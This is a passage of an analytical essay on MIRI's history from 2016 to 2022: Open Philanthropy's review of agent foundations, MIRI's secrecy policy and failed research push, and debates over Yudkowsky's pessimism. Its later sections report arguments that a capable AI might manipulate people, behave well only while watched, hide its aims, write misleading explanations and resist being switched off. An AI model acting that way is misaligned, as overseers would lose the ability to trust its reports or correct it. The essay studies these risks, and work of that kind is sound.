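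One adviser thought that developers would probably have to train systems to reason well and then test how reliable they were by experiment. Another pointed to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that had just beaten one of the world's best players. If AlphaGo can win from one position, it should also rate as winning an earlier position that leads there in one move. This resembles the logical consistency MIRI was studying, and the adviser expected that studying the real system would easily produce stronger results. This example is a good answer to the chess analogy, because people can build the player first and look for the theory afterwards.

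MIRI replied that its research problems don't depend on how anyone builds the AI. Soares agreed that practical AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, but he used logic because mathematicians already had good tools for making statements about what a program will do. He thought that any general AI would have to reason about calculations it had no time to finish, and that rules of thumb would probably work badly if they approximated an ideal method that didn't work. Soares and Fallenstein expected their research to help whether smarter-than-human AI arrived "in ten years or in one hundred years".

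I think Soares was right that every reasoner faces these problems. — 

But people face these problems too, and they get by without a theory. The existence of a problem therefore doesn't show that developers need a theoretical solution before they can build anything safe. MIRI would presumably answer that nobody has ever had to keep a human reliable through repeated rewrites into something far more intelligent.

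Soares thought the main disagreement was over how hard alignment would be without a principled understanding of the first smarter-than-human systems. He and the advisers agreed that people probably wouldn't have that understanding. He also thought basic research could change which kind of AI came first more easily than the advisers believed.

MIRI started the research partly because it believed that alignment is extremely hard without theory, and none of the theorems established that belief. *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda* (Soares 2015) described the agenda's problems as ones that people "must" solve to build reliably aligned AI. If that was right, a failure to solve them would be grim news, but it would matter much less to someone who doubted that they were necessary.

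MIRI did make some allowance for deep learning. In May 2016 it announced the second agenda, on making advanced machine-learning systems safe, and planned to split its research between the two agendas. MIRI described the variety of approaches in the new agenda as a hedge in case some of the problems proved unsolvable in practice.

### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, examined agent foundations in 2016. Its executive director, Karnofsky, had advised donors against giving to MIRI four years earlier. Open Philanthropy found MIRI unusually hard to assess because few outsiders had the right background, so it organised a much more thorough review than usual.

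MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, including an early, unpublished version of logical induction, and one dealt with reflective reasoning. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, partly to see what an extra researcher would add.

Its four technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as external reviewers. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, reviewed logical induction, because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand why MIRI thought its agenda mattered. At the end, the advisers and staff met for a day to compare their impressions.

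The best-received paper was by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, who had built software that partly gets around the Löbian obstacle. Given strong enough starting assumptions, a system can approve a chain of successors of any chosen length. The external reviewer estimated in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) that only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately.

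Reviewers were much less enthusiastic about two papers that led to logical induction. One paper gave a way to assign probabilities that respect the logical relations between claims, and a reviewer complained that its algorithm was hopelessly slow. An adviser also pointed out that a guarantee about what a system will eventually believe is not very reassuring if the system acts before then. The system could satisfy the guarantee while being certain of something false today, as long as it corrected itself later.

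The other paper was about learning to predict the results of calculations when those results arrive after longer and longer delays. One external reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results "in a day or two". Another thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, and longer to write a correct proof.

Overall, the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy summed up its advisers' discussion by comparing the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. The advisers thought a supervised student would have done considerably more.

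Most of them also did not think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risk from AI, though some thought it could help. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if, within 20 years, deep learning produced transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. That period runs to 2036, and frontier labs still rely on deep learning.

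One adviser listed a very fast takeoff among the circumstances in which the work might matter after all. People would have no time to study the real system, so they would have to rely on what they had already worked out. MIRI's research priorities therefore made more sense if you shared its expectation about takeoff, and a reader who rejects that expectation should probably give less weight to MIRI's view of what counts as progress.

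### How much the review counts against MIRI

Soares had sent Open Philanthropy his predictions before the reviews came in. He expected most external reviewers to be lukewarm, and gave the paper on delayed results an 8% chance of a good reception. MIRI (2016) acknowledged that the reviews were "generally negative" and said they mostly matched these predictions.

He did make two notable mistakes. He gave the Fallenstein and Kumar paper a 10% chance of a good external review, but it got an enthusiastic one. He also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result about delays incorrect, but a reviewer said the proofs had too many gaps for anyone to confirm it yet. Soares agreed that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications.

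MIRI had warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, their reaction was weak evidence against the work, but MIRI also had no outside evidence for it. The praise for Fallenstein and Kumar suggests that outsiders could sometimes recognise good work by MIRI. But their paper belonged to an established field with its own experts, while the work on logical uncertainty didn't fit neatly into any field.

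Logical induction, a later result, gave MIRI a better defence. Soares had said that neither of the poorly received papers was compelling alone, and that their value lay in how hard they were to combine. One dealt with respecting logical relations and the other with learning statistical patterns, and the simple methods for doing each conflicted, but logical induction did both. Most of the reviewers judged the papers before they could see this result, so they probably underestimated MIRI's progress on its own agenda, though that doesn't show that the agenda was relevant to real AI.

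Christiano tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers, and he had thought about these topics longest. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the alignment problem more deeply than the others. He had also collaborated with MIRI, so his opinion was less independent than theirs.

All four advisers had recently co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper with its own approach to making AI safe, and Amodei and Olah worked at OpenAI and Google Brain, where researchers were developing deep learning. The advisers were as well placed as anyone to judge whether MIRI's work would apply to neural networks, but they had already taken a side on the deeper question of whether AI can be safe without a theory.

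### Why MIRI got $500,000

MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015. Open Philanthropy considered giving it $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and paid for four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy instead gave $500,000 for one year, mainly because the reviews had left it unconvinced by the research.

The smaller grant rested largely on other considerations. Open Philanthropy was unsure of its assessment, and it knew that few other funders would support such unusual work if it turned out to be valuable. It credited MIRI with writing about alignment in depth as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else did. It also hoped the machine-learning agenda would prove more useful and wanted to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review. But it worried that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had put mainstream researchers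 off the subject, and that only one recent recruit had much practical experience of machine learning.

Open Philanthropy also valued MIRI's pessimism because it wanted some people in the field to focus on how standard approaches could fail. It noted that MIRI thought catastrophic accidents unusually likely and general safety measures unusually hard to build. Making the grant did not mean Open Philanthropy accepted MIRI's estimate of the risk, since a funder can want a dissenting view in the field without believing it.

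The grant shows that by 2016 pessimism could help MIRI raise money. But MIRI had been pessimistic for years by then, and its choice of research cost it a grant about six times the size. It kept working on both agent foundations and machine learning, though its funder plainly considered machine learning more promising. If money had been its main concern, it could have dropped agent foundations.

Open Philanthropy settled on $500,000 with some difficulty, and said it could have justified anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It also warned it was unlikely to keep renewing its support after two or three years without a stronger case for the research. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) describes a larger grant to MIRI the following year, made after an outstanding machine-learning researcher praised logical induction. Its advisers'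 opinions, on balance, still left Open Philanthropy sceptical.

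## 2017 to 2021: MIRI's own research fails and its public verdict turns grim

In 2017, the year of Open Philanthropy's larger grant, MIRI began a research programme that needed programmers as well as mathematicians. It could afford the programme because its annual appeal, *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017), had passed the last of its three targets by 27 December. MIRI recruited Edward Kmett, a prolific Haskell programmer, and aimed to hire ten new research staff over the next two years.

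Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting a network's internal values to make its errors smaller. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) worried that a system built this way would pursue something other than what its makers had trained it for. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for having descendants, yet people invented birth control. Soares wrote that MIRI wanted the programmers to help develop an alternative that would be as widely applicable as gradient descent but would produce systems that people could understand and direct.

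Nobody at MIRI expected to compete with ordinary machine learning, and Soares said the new methods wouldn't be sorting cat pictures any time soon. The researchers used the software to test their intuitions. They were aiming for what he called deconfusion, which meant being able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. For example, Soares was puzzled at ten that infinity plus eight is still infinity, but no longer puzzled at twenty, because he had learned better concepts that mathematicians had worked out since 1700. He thought that "optimization" and "aiming" an AI at a task still needed better concepts too.

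Outsiders would struggle to recognise progress, as with agent foundations. Soares conceded that the case for it rested mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from working demonstrations. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, said that if she didn't have the concept of deconfusion, MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane".

Soares was hopeful. He called MIRI's goal difficult but possible, and he thought it "very possible" that, with the right recruits, MIRI would clear up enough of the confusion before anyone built AGI. He also reported that none of his colleagues expected the new research to die soon.

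### Why MIRI stopped publishing

Soares also announced that MIRI would keep most new results to itself unless it saw a particular reason to release them, partly because he worried that its ideas could help people build more powerful AI. He used two earlier discoveries to show why MIRI couldn't tell in advance which ideas would do this. In interval arithmetic, a computer carries an upper and a lower bound through a calculation instead of a single rounded number. This makes the answer more trustworthy but no quicker to reach, so publishing a similar idea about AI would be harmless. Probability theory can't classify pictures by itself, but researchers relied on it when they developed machine learning, so publishing an idea like that could be risky.

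Researchers had also begun to censor themselves. Soares and others had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't had time to consider. They reported that they could think more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that the discussions would stay private.

Soares's remaining reasons were about time. He thought explaining MIRI's ideas to other people would slow the research down without helping anyone much. In his view, the ideas were still at the stage of Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of notes on electricity and magnetism, before James Clerk Maxwell expressed Faraday's discoveries in a few equations.

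He acknowledged that the policy would make it harder for MIRI to judge recruits and get advice from outside scientists, and harder for donors to know whether its work deserved their money. He expected these drawbacks to be substantial, and said they were why MIRI hadn't adopted the policy years earlier. MIRI could accept them now partly because money had become less scarce.

These are sensible reasons, but secrecy would also be convenient for a research group with no results. There is no sign that MIRI adopted the policy to hide a lack of results, and Soares volunteered the point about donors. But outsiders could no longer tell whether the secret research was promising or failing.

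In 2016 Open Philanthropy's reviewers were able to find gaps in a proof because MIRI gave them the paper. After 2018 nobody outside MIRI could check its main programme this way unless MIRI shared it in confidence. Yudkowsky's principle that a good argument makes the speaker's authority irrelevant doesn't help a reader who can't see the argument. MIRI still published some mathematics, but it warned that its public work did not represent its research as a whole. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* called MIRI the largest group devoted purely to existential risk from AI, so its nondisclosure policy probably hid much of the field's specialist work.

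### Jessica Taylor on who gains from short timelines

Jessica Taylor, who had worked on agent foundations at MIRI, published the essay "The AI Timelines Scam" in 2019. She began with an unnamed AI organisation that claimed AGI would probably arrive within twenty years and kept many of its reasons secret because revealing them would help people build AGI sooner. A colleague of hers called this a really good lie, since nobody could disprove it.

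MIRI fits the description only loosely. It had become secretive, but Soares had written that its staff disagreed a good deal about when AGI would come, and he didn't want a publication policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

Taylor argued that people who say a technology is close tend to raise more money. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted that his project would simulate a human brain within ten years. The European Union gave the Human Brain Project €1.3 billion, and by 2013 many people considered it a failure. Fear of a rival's progress can also attract funding. In 1982 Japan's government began an ambitious AI programme, and American companies and the US Defense Department started large programmes partly in response. The Japanese programme fell well short of its goals. By 1992 some American computer scientists were saying privately that their colleagues had perhaps exaggerated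 the threat to get government funding.

Taylor saw a similar pattern in discussions of AI risk. If a careless rival is about to build AGI, careful people need money to build it first, and have a reason to talk about it in private. She also thought the AI field discouraged doubters. When the researcher Gary Marcus pointed out things deep learning couldn't do, some of his colleagues told him to come back with a better method.

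She thought most of these people were deceiving themselves rather than consciously lying. She didn't find the technical arguments for short timelines convincing, but she left it to others to assess them.

Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, objected to calling it a "scam" when people honestly report conclusions they reached through biased reasoning. He also told Taylor that she could have written an equally compelling essay about bias towards *long* timelines. Other commenters more or less sketched that essay, noting that researchers who remembered earlier collapses in AI funding had good reason to sound cautious, and that several of the most famous researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, were then saying AGI was far away. Zachary Lipton, an AI professor whom Taylor had quoted, agreed with many of her points but said she had taken him slightly out of context.

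A commenter replied that nonprofits and academics have even more reason than companies to call a technology dangerous, because they sell advice and people want advice about technologies that frighten them. This argument fits MIRI better than Taylor's own examples do.

The commenters also argued about secrecy. If Alice thinks a topic is dangerous, she can't explain why without spreading the danger, so others have to decide whether to trust her. As a sensible compromise, someone suggested that Alice publish the dates she expects and a rough figure for how much of her estimate depends on reasons she won't share.

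Taylor gave a good reason to discount forecasts from anyone who uses them to raise money, but she didn't show that the forecasts were wrong. The people who talked up AI in 2019 were right about the broad point that it would soon matter a great deal. One commenter returned to the thread six years later and admitted to having been far too sceptical.

### The research push fails

In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress on its new research but disappointment with the concrete results. A year later, in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether MIRI had carried out the plan badly, the subject was too hard, or the theory behind the plan was wrong. MIRI told supporters in its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) that it was scaling the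 work back and looking for approaches more likely to succeed.

Some of the researchers left MIRI, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved on to new experiments. Work on agent foundations continued meanwhile. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, for example, were developing infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities you are considering.

MIRI gave up on the research partly because it was moving too slowly. Soares wrote that the field was working to a deadline, and that it was better to drop a slow project and try something else. To MIRI's credit, he was judging its own work by the same standard of speed that it applies to everyone else's.

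MIRI also put off its usual winter fundraiser until it had firmer plans to show donors, even though it expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020. This was honest but not much of a sacrifice, because Open Philanthropy had already given it $4.38 million that year. Large gifts of cryptocurrency followed in 2021.

A MIRI employee, giving a personal view in a comment on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, later wrote that the research push was "absolutely the right bet" and that it had produced essentially nothing. Both could be true, but outsiders who haven't seen the research cannot tell whether it was a good bet that lost or a bad bet.

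The failure does provide evidence about MIRI's judgement. In 2018 Soares judged the research by how promising it felt and how its strands seemed to connect, and within about two years he had given up on it as his main work. MIRI had used similar intuitions to decide that most other alignment research was unpromising. It said in 2020 that losing faith in its own approach had not made it less pessimistic about the alternatives.

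The failure of MIRI's research fits two explanations. MIRI may have been too hopeful about research in general, in which case its mistake is no reason to think better of anyone else's work. Or it may have judged its own ideas too favorably, in which case it may also have judged other people's too harshly and should have looked at them again.

### Yudkowsky calls the outlook "incredibly grim"

In September 2021 Yudkowsky answered questions from a group of mostly anonymous guests in an online chat. MIRI published the transcript that November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021). When asked what he would have alignment researchers work on if he could direct them all, he said he didn't know. He said the situation looked "incredibly grim" and he saw no way out through hard work alone. He thought the best anyone could do was prepare for a "miracle", meaning some development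 that his picture of the world didn't allow for.

Yudkowsky blamed technical difficulty more than politics. He expected that if a responsible company built AGI first, somebody else would build it between three months and two years later, perhaps with stolen code, and that it would soon reach people who would push it to lethal levels. He thought the first company could prevent this only by using its own AGI for something drastic, and that nobody could align an AGI that powerful in two years. When one guest replied that this sounded like a failure of humanity to coordinate, Yudkowsky answered that, given how much coordination was remotely plausible, the remaining problem was technical.

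He thought most of the field's work was "mostly fake or pointless or predictable", because researchers chose projects that they knew would succeed and lead to a paper. He made a few exceptions. Christiano's foundational ideas were all wrong, he said, but Christiano was one of the few people trying to have any, and ten more like him might make progress. He considered Chris Olah's attempts to see what goes on inside neural networks worthwhile, but expected them to achieve far too little, far too late. He also praised an idea of Taylor's.

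Several things he said are hard to reconcile with seeking money or attention. He told his guests that more funding would not obviously help, since it only produced more low-quality work. When a guest asked about making the public afraid of AI research, he doubted that it would gain more than a short delay, and he expected officials to conclude that their own country needed to build AGI first. In 2021 he was arguing against the kind of public alarm that later became MIRI's main work.

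The transcript also weakens Taylor's charge as it applies to MIRI. It opens with Soares's estimate of about an 85% chance of AGI by 2070. He gave his reasons openly, including that AI could now do many tasks people had once thought far beyond it. A forecast spread over 49 years isn't very useful for fundraising, although he added that he wouldn't be entitled to feel surprised if AGI came in two years.

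### The charge that MIRI thought only its own work was real

Evan Hubinger began mentoring the alignment researcher Adam Shimi in 2020, while Hubinger worked at MIRI. In an angry comment on *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Shimi wrote that some of the first and brightest thinkers on alignment had followed their own fascinations and called everyone else fakers. When they found that they weren't making progress, he wrote, they didn't so much change course as "declare everyone was still full of it". He later added a note asking readers to put "I feel like" in front of his judgements.

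This sounds like an accusation that Yudkowsky had become a pessimist to save face, since nobody can blame MIRI for failing at alignment if it is nearly impossible. Another commenter read it roughly that way and replied that the failure of MIRI's agenda wasn't enough to establish the accusation.

Shimi answered that he hadn't meant that. He was objecting to people who announced that everything was doomed without giving anyone concrete feedback. He thought this came partly from MIRI's long-standing belief that its own approach was the only real one. He expected to agree with many of Yudkowsky's criticisms of particular proposals, but he couldn't follow the step from "there are problems with all our current ideas" to the claims that everyone was faking it and that "we're all doomed".

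He had exaggerated what Yudkowsky said. "Mostly fake or pointless or predictable" is insulting, but a researcher can do predictable work in good faith. The complaint about feedback was also only partly fair. In 2020 Hubinger had published a long comparison of eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI. In late 2021 MIRI began publishing records of its arguments with other researchers, including Richard Ngo, Christiano and Rohin Shah. The records were complete and very lightly edited, according to an introduction reproduced in the forum thread *Feature request for the Nonlinear Library*.

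Some replies defended Yudkowsky's pessimism more directly. A commenter called Vaniver thought his record was strongest in identifying problems and understanding how they fit together. Vaniver suggested that in some situations the people who understand things best end up the most pessimistic. An engineer who has inspected a bridge may well be more worried than the people driving over it. But this only shows that expertise and pessimism can go together, and a selection effect could produce the same pattern.

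The commenter who had questioned the face-saving story also pointed out that nearly everyone holds opinions that favor their own work. People who expect alignment to be easy often have careers, skills and contacts in the AI industry that would be worth less if they were wrong. This is a fair reply to anyone who suspects only MIRI of bias. Shimi accepted the point but thought it counted more against MIRI, because many researchers who worked on aligning ordinary machine learning had changed their minds several times, while in his view MIRI did so only under tremendous pressure. He admitted that he might think differently if he knew more about MIRI's internal debates, which its secrecy also hid from outsiders.

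MIRI had a low opinion of other approaches before its own research failed. Soares wrote in 2018 that even if researchers made current systems much more robust, an AGI built on similar principles would still be too opaque to align. A wish to save face in 2020 can't explain why he formed this opinion, though it could have made him less willing to revise it.

### What the failure shows about alignment

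A group of clever people at MIRI worked on alignment for years and got almost nowhere. Whether their failure supports MIRI's pessimism, as it seems to, depends on how likely they were to fail even if the problem were easier than MIRI believes.

Some invented figures make this clearer. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that alignment is extremely hard. If it is, you would expect MIRI's programme to fail with 95% probability. If alignment is manageable and MIRI merely has the wrong approach, you would still expect failure with 90% probability, because most ambitious research fails. After hearing that it failed, you should put the chance that alignment is extremely hard at

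(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51

or about 51%. With the same figures, you would need around forty independent failures of this kind to bring you to 90%. A success would have taught you much more. It had a 5% chance if alignment was extremely hard and a 10% chance otherwise, so it would have brought you down from 50% to about 33%.

The result depends most on the 90%. Someone with great faith in MIRI's researchers might have given them only a 40% chance of failing if alignment was manageable, and the failure would then raise the 50% to about 70%. But that much faith is hard to justify. Soares called the project blue-sky research, and MIRI was trying to replace the foundations of a method that thousands of people had spent decades developing. Two of Soares's three possible explanations for the failure were also about MIRI rather than alignment itself.

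The failure matters more for a verdict on pace, because it removed one way someone might have solved the problem in time. Suppose you gave MIRI's programme a 10% chance of doing so and everyone else together an independent 20% chance. Your total would fall from 28% to 20% when MIRI failed. If you gave MIRI the same 10% but everyone else only 2%, your total would fall from about 12% to 2%.

This is probably the step that Shimi couldn't follow. If you already believe that nobody else's ideas will work, and then yours fail, it is reasonable to despair, and you needn't be protecting your pride to do so. But nearly all of the despair comes from the 2%, and MIRI's failure was no evidence for that number. MIRI had to defend it with arguments about what other researchers were doing.

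### Yudkowsky's other reasons for pessimism

Yudkowsky gave several such arguments in the 2021 discussion. The main one, which he also pressed on Christiano, was that good behaviour in a weak AI may not carry over to a strong one. Suppose you train a young AI to answer that 2 + 2 = 5 in certain contexts, then make it far more intelligent without further training. He expected it to work out the correct answer, because the general ability that makes it good at arithmetic is more fundamental than the exception you added. He thought training it not to manipulate people would fail for a similar reason, and that nobody would survive to correct the mistake. Manipulation is useful for many goals, and an AI that can foresee the results of its actions could invent the tactic without ever having seen it succeed.

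One guest doubted this. The guest agreed that superficial fixes might break, but thought that developers would need deep fixes to make an AI useful at all and that there would be signs of trouble first. Yudkowsky replied that a very intelligent AI would also have a reason to hide what it was doing. Neither had an experiment to support their view.

He also argued that people can't check the work they would most need from a superintelligence. For example, no human can look at a DNA sequence and be sure what the resulting protein will eventually do. Another guest suggested having the AI explain its reasoning so that people could check the explanation. Yudkowsky thought an untrustworthy superintelligence could write an explanation that fooled them, so they would need some reason to trust the AI before reading it.

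Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who was much more optimistic than Yudkowsky, proposed running only software that came with a mathematical proof of safety. Yudkowsky had wanted that kind of assurance in 2008, but he now asked what the theorem would prove. You can prove that a computer multiplies the numbers in a neural network accurately, but that doesn't show whether the system is trying to hurt anyone. Deep learning had made him more pessimistic partly because it put the assurance he wanted out of reach.

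These arguments are better evidence than MIRI's failure because anyone can examine them. But they are almost entirely predictions about systems that didn't exist in 2021, and they are more convincing as explanations of why certain methods might fail than as evidence that every method will.

Yudkowsky did change his mind about takeoff. He said that events had gone even further in his direction than the position he had defended against Hanson, which seems a generous assessment of his own record. He had expected design to matter most, and he now admitted that he was unpleasantly surprised by how little of it powerful AI took, since developers could get there largely by adding computing power. He therefore thought it more plausible that AI would spend a while around or somewhat above human level before any intelligence explosion began, but he said it wasn't clear that this would help.

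## 2022: The dispute over how far to trust Yudkowsky's estimates

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, by another writer on the forum, summarises him as claiming that humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plausible strategy or is on track to find one. On this summary, he also claims that the right response is to maximise the log odds of survival, and that people will do this best if they think of their work as helping humanity die with dignity.

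If survival has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p). Yudkowsky counted dignity in bits:

dignity = log₂(p / (1 − p))

Each doubling of the odds of survival adds one bit, whether the chance rises from 50% to 67% or from 0.01% to 0.02%. *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* quotes Yudkowsky's own example, a project that raises the chance "from approximately 0% to still approximately 0%". Someone who expects to fail can use this scale to choose between projects, but not to estimate how likely failure is.

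The date left many readers unsure whether he meant it. A MIRI employee explained, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's approval, that only the title and one answer near the end were jokes. The employee also denied that everyone at MIRI was equally gloomy. Five MIRI researchers who answered a survey the year before had put the chance of catastrophe at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. All of these are high, but the implied chance of avoiding catastrophe ranges from 2% to 34%, a seventeenfold difference.

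Soares had long been pessimistic. In 2014, before he ran MIRI, a newspaper reported that he saw only a 5% chance of building sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. He did change his estimate of humanity's chances in response to events, though the events were political. It rose above 10% after a conference in Puerto Rico, where some influential people in AI impressed him, and fell again when he decided that they understood the problem less well than he had thought.

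"Death with Dignity" contained hardly any argument that alignment would fail, but many readers took it very seriously. One commented that they deferred to Yudkowsky and MIRI on which outcome was most likely, because MIRI's reasoning had seemed so good whenever they could check it.

### The arguments in "AGI Ruin"

Yudkowsky gave his arguments on 5 June 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, which he called "a poorly organized list of individual rants". He began by saying that he would accept a powerful AI that could do something decisive for the world with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and that he didn't need a proof of safety or an AI with perfect values. This was a lower standard than in 2008, when he had wanted something close to mathematical proof, so critics can't attribute his later pessimism to an impossibly high standard of safety.

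Yudkowsky also thought alignment was possible in principle. He said that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months, because the methods that work would turn out to be simple. But he expected that nobody would find those methods in time, and that there would be no second chance after a serious failure.

The time limit comes from competition. Yudkowsky guessed that two years after the leading developer gained the ability to destroy the world, five others would have it too. In his view, the leader would therefore have to use its AI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else. His example was burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He said he wasn't recommending this, only showing roughly how much power was necessary. He thought an AI that could do anything on that scale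 would be dangerous unless its makers had already aligned it.

An AI's makers would have to train it under safe conditions and hope that its good behaviour carried over to dangerous ones. Yudkowsky had made this point to Christiano in 2021, but in 2022 he tried to estimate how many problems would stay hidden. An AI may behave well to deceive the people watching it, a problem that appears only in fairly capable systems. If we have no idea whether this problem appears early or late compared with the others, we might guess that it falls in the middle. About half of the problems of aligning a superintelligence would then appear only after the AI could hide them.

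The "half" comes only from assuming ignorance, as Yudkowsky acknowledged. The same is true of much of the list. Each item is a reason to expect difficulty, and readers can judge it on its merits. But the step from the list to near-certain failure depends on Yudkowsky's sense of how hard the difficulties would be to overcome, so readers who accepted that step were mostly trusting him.

### Garfinkel's examples

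Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, which appeared the same month, that people were trusting Yudkowsky too much. He thought Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no more weight than those of any other smart person who has thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits of percent, which he called extremely high. He also noted that Yudkowsky had never asked people to defer to him.

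Garfinkel's earliest example concerned nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky wrote that the engineer Eric Drexler was guessing it would arrive in 2013, and that his own guess was "no later than 2010". He was virtually certain that people would misuse it, and thought they would wipe themselves out unless somebody built a superintelligence first. The technology did not arrive. Garfinkel conceded that Yudkowsky was young, but thought the forecast relevant because, as with AI, Yudkowsky was far more confident than other people that a new technology would soon kill everyone.

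In 2001 Yudkowsky expected MIRI's small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". MIRI sponsored a new programming language called Flare for this purpose. According to its documentation, Flare would solve problems that no other language realistically could. By 2005 Yudkowsky was telling potential recruits that his latest theory might let a few brilliant people build such an AI. Garfinkel thought this work had been of little clear use to anyone developing AI, though he admitted he hadn't properly read some of it.

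These two predictions failed outright. Both set too early a date for a powerful technology, and someone who makes that mistake about AI will think alignment researchers have less time than they do. But in the second, Yudkowsky also greatly overestimated what a handful of clever people at MIRI could achieve through research, and MIRI arguably did so again with the programme it began in 2017. If he has a general tendency, it is to make dramatic and confident predictions more than gloomy ones.

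Garfinkel also judged that Hanson's side of the 2008 debate with Yudkowsky had held up better, because by 2022 developers were relying on enormous amounts of computing power and data. He admitted that Hanson had also erred by praising Cyc, a project Garfinkel considered a dead end.

Garfinkel also thought Yudkowsky's reasons had been weak. For example, Yudkowsky pointed out that a person's genetic information takes up less than a gigabyte. Garfinkel granted that ten million lines of code might therefore be enough to train a system that could do whatever a person can, but he thought computing power could still be the main obstacle to building it.

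Garfinkel was less fair about the speed of takeoff. He wrote that Yudkowsky had found growth of twenty orders of magnitude in about a week at least plausible, although Yudkowsky had largely rejected that figure in the debate. Garfinkel quoted the rejection in a footnote but thought that ten orders of magnitude with a delay would still be an extreme prediction. It would be extreme, but nobody in 2022 could say the prediction had failed, because no AI had yet reached the stage at which Yudkowsky expected the jump.

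Yudkowsky recalled putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s. Garfinkel thought the arguments of the time couldn't support such a high figure, because they usually assumed a very fast takeoff and many researchers had since stopped finding the case for one compelling. He was criticizing Yudkowsky's confidence, and nothing that has happened could show that a 50% estimate was wrong.

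### Coherence arguments

The most technical example concerned a family of arguments about consistent preferences. Imagine an agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent for each swap. A trader could lead it round in circles until it had no money left. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences avoid this and a few other inconsistencies behaves as if it had given every outcome x a number u(x), called its utility. It then chooses the option with the highest expected utility:

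EU = Σ p(x) · u(x)

where p(x) is the probability of the outcome x under that option. In 2016 Yudkowsky gave an argument of this kind a prominent place in an introduction to AI risk. If a powerful AI doesn't waste its resources, it should look like something that maximises a utility function. An AI that single-mindedly maximises almost anything has reasons to acquire more resources and to stop people from switching it off.

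Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that the theorem rules out very little. If utility can depend on everything an agent does from beginning to end, then any behaviour maximises some utility function, because you can give that behaviour a utility of 1 and every alternative a utility of 0. A robot that only twitches can maximise such a function without seeking resources. The frightening conclusion requires a further reason to think that an AI will care about the state of the world in a simple, ambitious way.

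Garfinkel found the objection convincing and concluded that Yudkowsky had overrated the argument. He acknowledged that he didn't know how many alignment researchers agreed. A disputed argument is also much weaker evidence of bad judgement than a dated prediction that failed.

Garfinkel ended by complaining that he had not seen Yudkowsky acknowledge his failed forecasts or become more cautious because of them. Yudkowsky had disavowed everything he wrote before 2003, but as far as Garfinkel could tell, he mostly regretted having taken so long to worry about alignment.

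### The replies

Anyone looks bad if you list only their mistakes. Garfinkel had described his examples as cherry-picked and said a full survey would make a better impression, but he thought the method was fair for someone who already had a very high reputation and often drew attention to his own successes.

A commenter compared the nanotechnology forecast to the foolish essays that everyone writes at school. Garfinkel answered that very few people in their late teens and early twenties decide that a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, then found an organisation and spend years working to prevent it. This is a good answer about nanotechnology, but it doesn't fix the problem with choosing examples because they were failures. Such examples can show that Yudkowsky makes a certain kind of mistake, but not how often he raises a false alarm. To find that out, you would also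 need to know about the technologies that didn't alarm him.

Richard Ngo, a researcher whose debates with Yudkowsky MIRI had published, disputed the conclusion. He considered Yudkowsky one of the best few thinkers in the world on a very difficult topic. He argued that most people without a mixed record have no record at all, because they have never made any big claims, and that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He also thought it counted strongly in Yudkowsky's favour that effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, had moved a long way towards his views over the previous decade.

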